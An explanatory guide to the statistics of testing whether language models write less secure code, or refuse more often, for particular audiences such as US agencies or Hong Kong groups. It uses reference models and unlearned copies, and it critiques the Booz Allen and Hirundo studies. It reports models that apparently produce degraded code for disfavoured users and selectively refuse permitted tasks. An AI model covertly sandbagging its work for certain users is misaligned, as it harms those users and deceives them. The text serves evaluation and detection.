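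*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind and a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Both come from an earlier study that also included positive controls, which are changes already known to have an effect. In a coding test, the positive control could be an instruction to skip input checks. If that instruction clearly raised the rate of vulnerable code but the Tibet label didn't, the null result for the label would be more convincing. If even the instruction made no visible difference, the tester would know that the tasks or the scorer were at fault.

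## Compare the same prompts across models

Suppose the label "for a US federal agency" reliably makes a model's code less secure on a fixed set of tasks. The model may be doing worse work for Americans, or the label may have made the job harder, for example by implying that the code needs audit logs and several levels of access. Testing other models can help separate these explanations, because if the label makes the job harder, models not expected to disfavour the audience should do worse too. Subtracting their change from the first model's change gives the excess effect.

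### Subtracting another model's change

Let S₀ and S₁ be the suspect model's vulnerability rates without and with the label, and R₀ and R₁ the reference model's. Then

excess effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. If the label raises the suspect model's rate from 20% to 35% and the reference model's from 15% to 22%, the excess effect is 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points.

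The calculation assumes that, without any bias, the label would have changed both rates by the same amount. This assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to bias. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gemini's solve rate was on average 1.5 points lower with a persona than without one, while GPT-OSS's was 4.5 points higher. If Gemini is the suspect and GPT-OSS the reference, Gemini has an average excess effect of 6 points against the personas, regardless of their nationality. Measuring S₀ and R₀ with placebo labels instead of no label largely solves this problem, because each model's general response to an audience label cancels out.

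The excess effect is also harder to measure, because chance affects four rates instead of two. If both models have similar rates, a tester needs twice as many responses in each group. Detecting an excess of 8.2 points, the size of CrowdStrike's difference, takes about 820 responses per group, or nearly 3,300 in total. Using four reference models lowers this to about 510 per group, but there are then ten groups, so the total rises to about 5,100. Calculating the excess separately for each task and then averaging helps, because a task on which the label really does demand more work will show a large change in both models, and much of that change will cancel.

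Finding that a label has a significant effect in one model but not in another doesn't show that the models differ, though some testers report this instead of subtracting one effect from the other. In an invented example, a label adds 8 points in the suspect model and 4 in the reference model, each with a standard error of 3.5. The first effect is significant (z = 2.3) and the second is not (z = 1.1). But the excess is 4 points with a standard error of 4.9, which is not significant (z = 0.8).

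### The choice of scale can reverse the result

In another invented example, the label raises the reference model's rate from 10% to 20% and the suspect model's from 30% to 45%. The suspect model's rate rises by more percentage points (15 against 10), but it grows by a smaller factor (1.5 against 2.0), and so do its odds (1.9 against 2.25). Two testers with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about bias against the audience, depending on which measure they used.

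Each scale assumes something different about how a harder task affects an unbiased model. The table shows the rate expected from the suspect model with the label, if it were unbiased, under five of these assumptions. Each expected rate is based on how the reference model's rate changed.

| What the label does in both models | Expected rate | Observed rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a feature that both get wrong equally often | 38% | 7 points worse |
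| Adds the same number of points | 40% | 5 points worse |
| Multiplies the odds by the same factor | 49% | 4 points better |
| Multiplies the number of decisions by the same factor | 53% | 8 points better |
| Multiplies the rate by the same factor | 60% | 15 points better |

The fourth row follows from the formula for independent decisions. The reference model's rise from 10% to 20% implies about 2.1 times as many decisions, and a model that starts at 30% would then reach 1 − 0.7^2.1, or about 53%. In the first row, the label makes both models add the same difficult component, such as file uploads, and they handle it equally badly. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions. A tester who knows which features the models added can at least judge which assumption fits better.

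The scales agree on which model degraded more when both models start from the same rate. If the reference model had gone from 30% to 40%, the suspect model's rise to 45% would be larger on every scale. Testers should therefore look for a reference model with a similar baseline, or concentrate on tasks where the two baselines are close, selecting those tasks with separate runs. The scales also agree when the suspect model gets worse and the reference model doesn't. If the suspect model has both the higher baseline and the larger ratio, it also has the larger change in points and in odds.

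### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen gave the same prompts to four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In four of the eight tasks, the model had to write new code: a system for PayPal and card payments, a web application with an admin panel, an internal admin console and a login service. In three others, it had to add a feature to existing software, such as exporting user records. In the last, it had to audit a program of about 700 lines in which the testers had planted ten vulnerabilities.

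The testers combined these tasks with 27 versions of the system prompt. One had no label, and four had neutral labels: a football fan-club website, a personal blog, a hobby photographer's portfolio and a local restaurant. The others named American and Chinese organizations, engineers at particular companies, groups and causes that Beijing opposes, and the Islamic State. The request stayed the same word for word. This design improves on CrowdStrike's, which had no neutral geopolitical labels, but the appendix doesn't give separate results for the four neutral ones.

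The study comprised 3,389 runs in English and Chinese, but the testers scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. The appendix attributes the shortfall to refusals, but refusals can hardly explain all of it. The five models refused an average of 35% of the time on the study's most sensitive tasks. Even if they had refused that often on every task, about 2,200 runs would have remained. Perhaps the audits produced no new code to score, or the analysis of the Chinese responses was unfinished.

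Five models, eight tasks and 27 prompts make 1,080 combinations in each language, so there was less than one scored run per combination on average, even if every run was in English. The testers repeated what they call key tests up to 15 times, so other combinations must have had very little data.

The main result is how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the code was for a US government agency. Fox News reported the increases by model. The excess ratios below are each model's ratio divided by that of Claude or of Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model whose score stayed the same.

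| Model | Change | Ratio | Excess ratio against Claude | Excess ratio against Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 2.30 | 2.80 | 2.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Qwen3-Coder stands out against either reference, but DeepSeek's result depends almost entirely on which one is used. DeepSeek has an excess of 28% against Claude, but Kimi has one of 22% even though its own score didn't change. Most of DeepSeek's apparent bias therefore comes from Claude's improvement. Federal agencies have strict security rules, and the label may have prompted Claude to take extra care. A model that doesn't respond to the label this way serves its American users less well than Claude does, but it isn't degrading their code.

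It is also unclear what the score measures. The appendix doesn't include its formula, but at one point describes Kimi's "vulnerability density" as flat. If the score is the number of flaws per line, Claude could have improved by 18% by writing 22% more code with the same number of flaws. Length is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-Coder, which would have had to write less than half as much code for the agency. The text also omits the scores behind the percentages, so the excess effect is unknown in absolute terms.

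Booz Allen published no confidence intervals. As a rough illustration, suppose each model wrote 15 programs with the label and 15 without, the unlabelled programs averaged one flaw each, and flaws occur independently. Only the 15 comes from the appendix, which gives it as the maximum number of repeats. The 95% interval for Qwen3-Coder's ratio would then run from 1.3 to 4.2, but MiniMax's would run from 0.6 to 2.4 and Claude's from 0.4 to 1.7. Even with 60 programs in each condition, the intervals for MiniMax (0.85 to 1.7) and Claude (0.6 to 1.2) would include no change. On these assumptions, the results would support the finding of worse code for only one of the four Chinese models, instead of three.

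These results may come from a single task. The example beside them is the admin console, and Help Net Security describes the comparison as one test in which each model built that console twice. An unbiased model might also add features to an admin console for a government agency. The most useful comparison would be with another of the 27 prompts, "for a People's Republic of China central government agency", but the appendix doesn't report it. If Qwen3-Coder's code were just as bad for the Chinese agency, the cause would be government work in general rather than hostility to the United States.

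In some experiments, the testers replaced the short label with a description of several sentences. The American persona works for a defense contractor, must meet military cybersecurity standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The Chinese persona's description cites a Chinese security standard. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer who should build the project. Comparing the American persona with the neutral one would therefore test the effect of a security instruction as well as nationality. This probably doesn't affect the 130% figure, because although the chart's heading mentions a persona, its caption and example refer to the short agency label. The appendix also contains a better-matched pair of personas with nearly identical descriptions, one at a Chinese telecoms company and the other at a company following American telecoms standards, but gives no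 scores for them.

Booz Allen tested refusals with a better comparison, using 20 requests written on behalf of American agencies. Most were in pairs that differed only in the adversary. For example, one request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, and its counterpart was for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. A model that refuses military or police work in general should refuse both. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But its refusal rates for tasks related to China contradict this: 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek, compared with 2% for Claude. Two of the 11 requests about China, an app for whistleblowers and a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad, also have no Russian counterpart in the list.

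Those refusals are not evidence of insecure code. Kimi refused about a third of these tasks, citing Chinese law, but its vulnerability score didn't change for the US agency. The mirrored requests could also test security if someone scored the detection tools that the models agreed to write. Without such a pair, the comparison can't separate degraded code from a harder task. The appendix describes a missile-telemetry program by MiniMax as buggier than the model's baseline code, but missile telemetry may be harder to program than the baseline tasks.

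Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a US government contractor that wants the government to ban the models, and it advertises its own tools for evaluating them. That makes the missing intervals and scores more important. But its report acknowledges that intent is unproven.

### Choosing the reference models

A good reference model is about as capable as the suspect model at the tasks being tested. Similar baselines reduce the problem of scale, and similar abilities make it more likely that both models will understand what a label implies. In Vero and colleagues' tests, a general security reminder clearly helped only the reasoning models, so a label that hints at strict requirements could produce an excess effect in a simpler model that has no bias. In CrowdStrike's test, the Western reasoning model with a baseline of 16% is therefore a much better reference for DeepSeek-R1,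 at 19%, than the model at 51%.

The reference models should also come from several developers. If Claude is the only American model in the test, you can't tell whether a difference is due to its country or to something specific to Claude. Even if country made no difference, Claude would have the most favourable change of the five models by chance in one test out of five. With four models from each country, the chance that all four American models would do better than all four Chinese ones is 1 in 70.

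It is best to choose the reference models before running the test, because a model picked afterwards for its steady score may have been steady only by chance. Kimi, for example, looks like a good reference in hindsight because it is subject to the same Chinese rules as the other three models and its score didn't change, but that stability may have been luck.

A model's brand is a poor guide to its independence. Luria reports that Cursor built its coding model on Kimi, that Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen, and that 70% of newly fine-tuned models now start from a Chinese one. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, measured a bias that such models can inherit. The study tested two models built on Qwen, one from Perplexity and one from Cloudflare, that decide what an AI system may answer, search for or do. It gave these small "decision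 models" 496 matched pairs of requests, one about China and one about somewhere else, and compared how strongly they favoured restricting each. On a 100-point scale, support for restriction was higher for the requests about China by 16 points in Perplexity's model and 15.8 points in Cloudflare's. Anyone who used Cloudflare's model as an American reference for Perplexity's would find an excess of only 0.2 points and miss the bias.

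In the same test, Google's decision model had a gap of 5.1 points and OpenAI's had a gap of −0.2. Perplexity's excess is therefore 10.9 points against Google's model and 16.2 against OpenAI's. Subtracting Google's 5.1 points is right to the extent that they reflect real differences between the paired requests, as some of them may. But if Google's model has a bias of its own, subtracting it hides part of Perplexity's. These figures come from Hirundo, which sells corrections for such biases, and they concern restrictions instead of code. The same problem can occur with code when Western and Chinese models learn from much of the same public material, because the subtraction removes any fault they all share from the excess effect.

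A reference model's bias can also exaggerate the excess. Claude might write better code for American government agencies than for anyone else, perhaps because its training data contains so many American security standards. Repeating the prompts with, say, Canadian, Indian and Brazilian agencies would show whether Claude improves for government agencies in general. Testers should therefore report the change in every model along with the excess, and compare only tasks that both models answered, since refusals can change the mix of tasks.

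### Comparing a model with an altered copy of itself

The closest reference is a copy of the suspect model without the suspected cause of the bias. The two have the same original training data and nearly the same coding skill, so a label that makes the job harder should affect them almost equally. Hirundo, an Israeli cybersecurity startup according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, tried this with a compact version of Qwen3-Coder in October 2026. To remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, it used what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model forget a particular behaviour. Hirundo publishes the resulting copy as "Westernized".

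Luria, who wrote the company's account, describes a test with a single task from *BaxBench*, a web service where users register, log in and store a private secret. Each model wrote the service 190 times for each of three clients, a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Each also wrote 380 neutral versions, half with no client label and half for Booz Allen's football fan club. For another 210 apps per model, the prompt included a security instruction. The researchers then attacked every app that ran and counted it as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

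*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that 70% of the original model's apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for the Chinese contractor. With the security instruction, the figures were 74% for the US contractor and 59% for neutral clients. Nearly half the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of those for neutral clients. None of these three gaps was significant in the modified copy.

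The test relied on successful attacks, which are better evidence than a judge's opinion, and the wording of the task never changed. Since the researchers ran the model themselves, no filter on Alibaba's servers could have interfered. But Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. If the researchers chose it using separate runs, the 11-point gap is a fair estimate for this task and probably too high for others. If they reused the same runs, the estimate is too high for this task as well.

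With only one task, noise from the prompt's wording also can't average out. Adding labels for an Indian and a Brazilian defense contractor would show how much the rate varies when nationality shouldn't matter. If the rates for those two were 60% and 69%, the gap between the American and Chinese contractors would be little evidence of targeting.

Hirundo's gap is far smaller than the one Booz Allen reported for Qwen3-Coder, though the two are hard to compare. If flaws occur independently, a rise in the share of apps with at least one flaw from 59% to 70% implies about 35% more flaws, and a rise to 74% implies about 51% more. A 130% increase in flaws would have raised the share to 87%. The studies also used different labels, tasks and ways to find flaws, and perhaps different versions of the model.

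### Why did the gap close?

A gap can stop being significant without getting smaller, and even a smaller gap doesn't show that a bias has disappeared. If all 190 apps in each group count, the original gap of 11 points has a z of about 2.2. The gap with the security instruction has a similar z by the same reconstruction, and the Hong Kong gap appears to have one close to that. Results this near the significance threshold often fail to repeat. If the three true gaps are as large as the measured ones, another batch of apps from the unmodified model would have about a 6% chance of showing no significant gap in any of the three comparisons. If the true gaps are half as large, which is plausible after selecting the clearest task, the chance is about 50%.

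The better test is a difference-in-differences between the original and the copy. Even if the copy's gap between the two contractors were zero and its rates were around 60%, the gap would have fallen by 11 points with a standard error of 7 (z = 1.6). Chance alone would produce a change that large about 11% of the time. Three gaps that all closed would be stronger evidence, but some shrinkage was likely anyway because Hirundo picked comparisons in which the original model had a large gap. Running a fresh batch from the original model alongside the copy would show how much shrinkage to expect.

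If the gap really closed, it could have done so in several ways. The first row below shows the measured rates, and the rates in the other rows are invented.

| | US contractor | Chinese contractor | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 59% | 11 | 1.19 |
| Copy treats Americans as well as it treated the Chinese | 59% | 59% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Copy writes safer code for everyone | 14% | 11.8% | 2.2 | 1.19 |
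| Copy writes worse code for the Chinese contractor | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the gap would be far from statistically significant with 190 apps per group, although the copy still favours the Chinese contractor by the same ratio. In the last row, the bias is gone, but the code written for Americans is no safer. Only the copy's own rates distinguish these cases, so they matter more than a statement that the gap vanished.

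*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that on ten other programming tasks, the copy's apps were hackable about as often as the original's, so a general improvement in security is unlikely. The copy also still had one significant gap between the US contractor and neutral clients, and Hirundo thinks the effect has shifted from the country to the type of organization. If so, mentioning a defense contractor affects the code even in a model that has lost its political training, as you would expect if the label changes the job itself. Someone comparing the original model's apps for the US contractor and the fan club would then have mistaken this effect for bias against Americans.

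Luria claims that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. That is almost certainly true of any model that runs on the tester's own computer without extra filters. The more interesting claim is that alignment with the Party causes the gap. This follows only if the alteration changed nothing else that affects security, and any extra training can change how a model writes code. A tester could check by giving another copy the same amount of training on an unrelated subject, such as training it to forget football. If the gap closed in that copy too, political alignment would explain little of it. The tester should also repeat both kinds of training several times, because a single altered copy is only one sample of what the method produces.

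An altered copy may also keep some of the bias. Leybovich reports that when Hirundo patched 17 decision models, the bias against requests about China fell by 46% to 82%. If the coding copy kept a similar share, a true bias of 12 points would show up as an excess of only 5.5 to 9.8 points. The alteration could also go too far and make the model favour Americans, so the Chinese contractor's rates are needed too.

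Altered copies from different makers would be more convincing. At least two companies have altered Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic AI edited the model's weights to reduce the share of censored answers to sensitive questions from 87% to 4%. Nous Research used extra training to cut propaganda in the model's answers from 22% to 1%, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. A tester could give the original and both copies the same coding tasks, with American, Chinese and placebo labels. If the original had a security gap between labels and both copies lost it without a general change in security, the loss would probably not be a side effect of one company's method.
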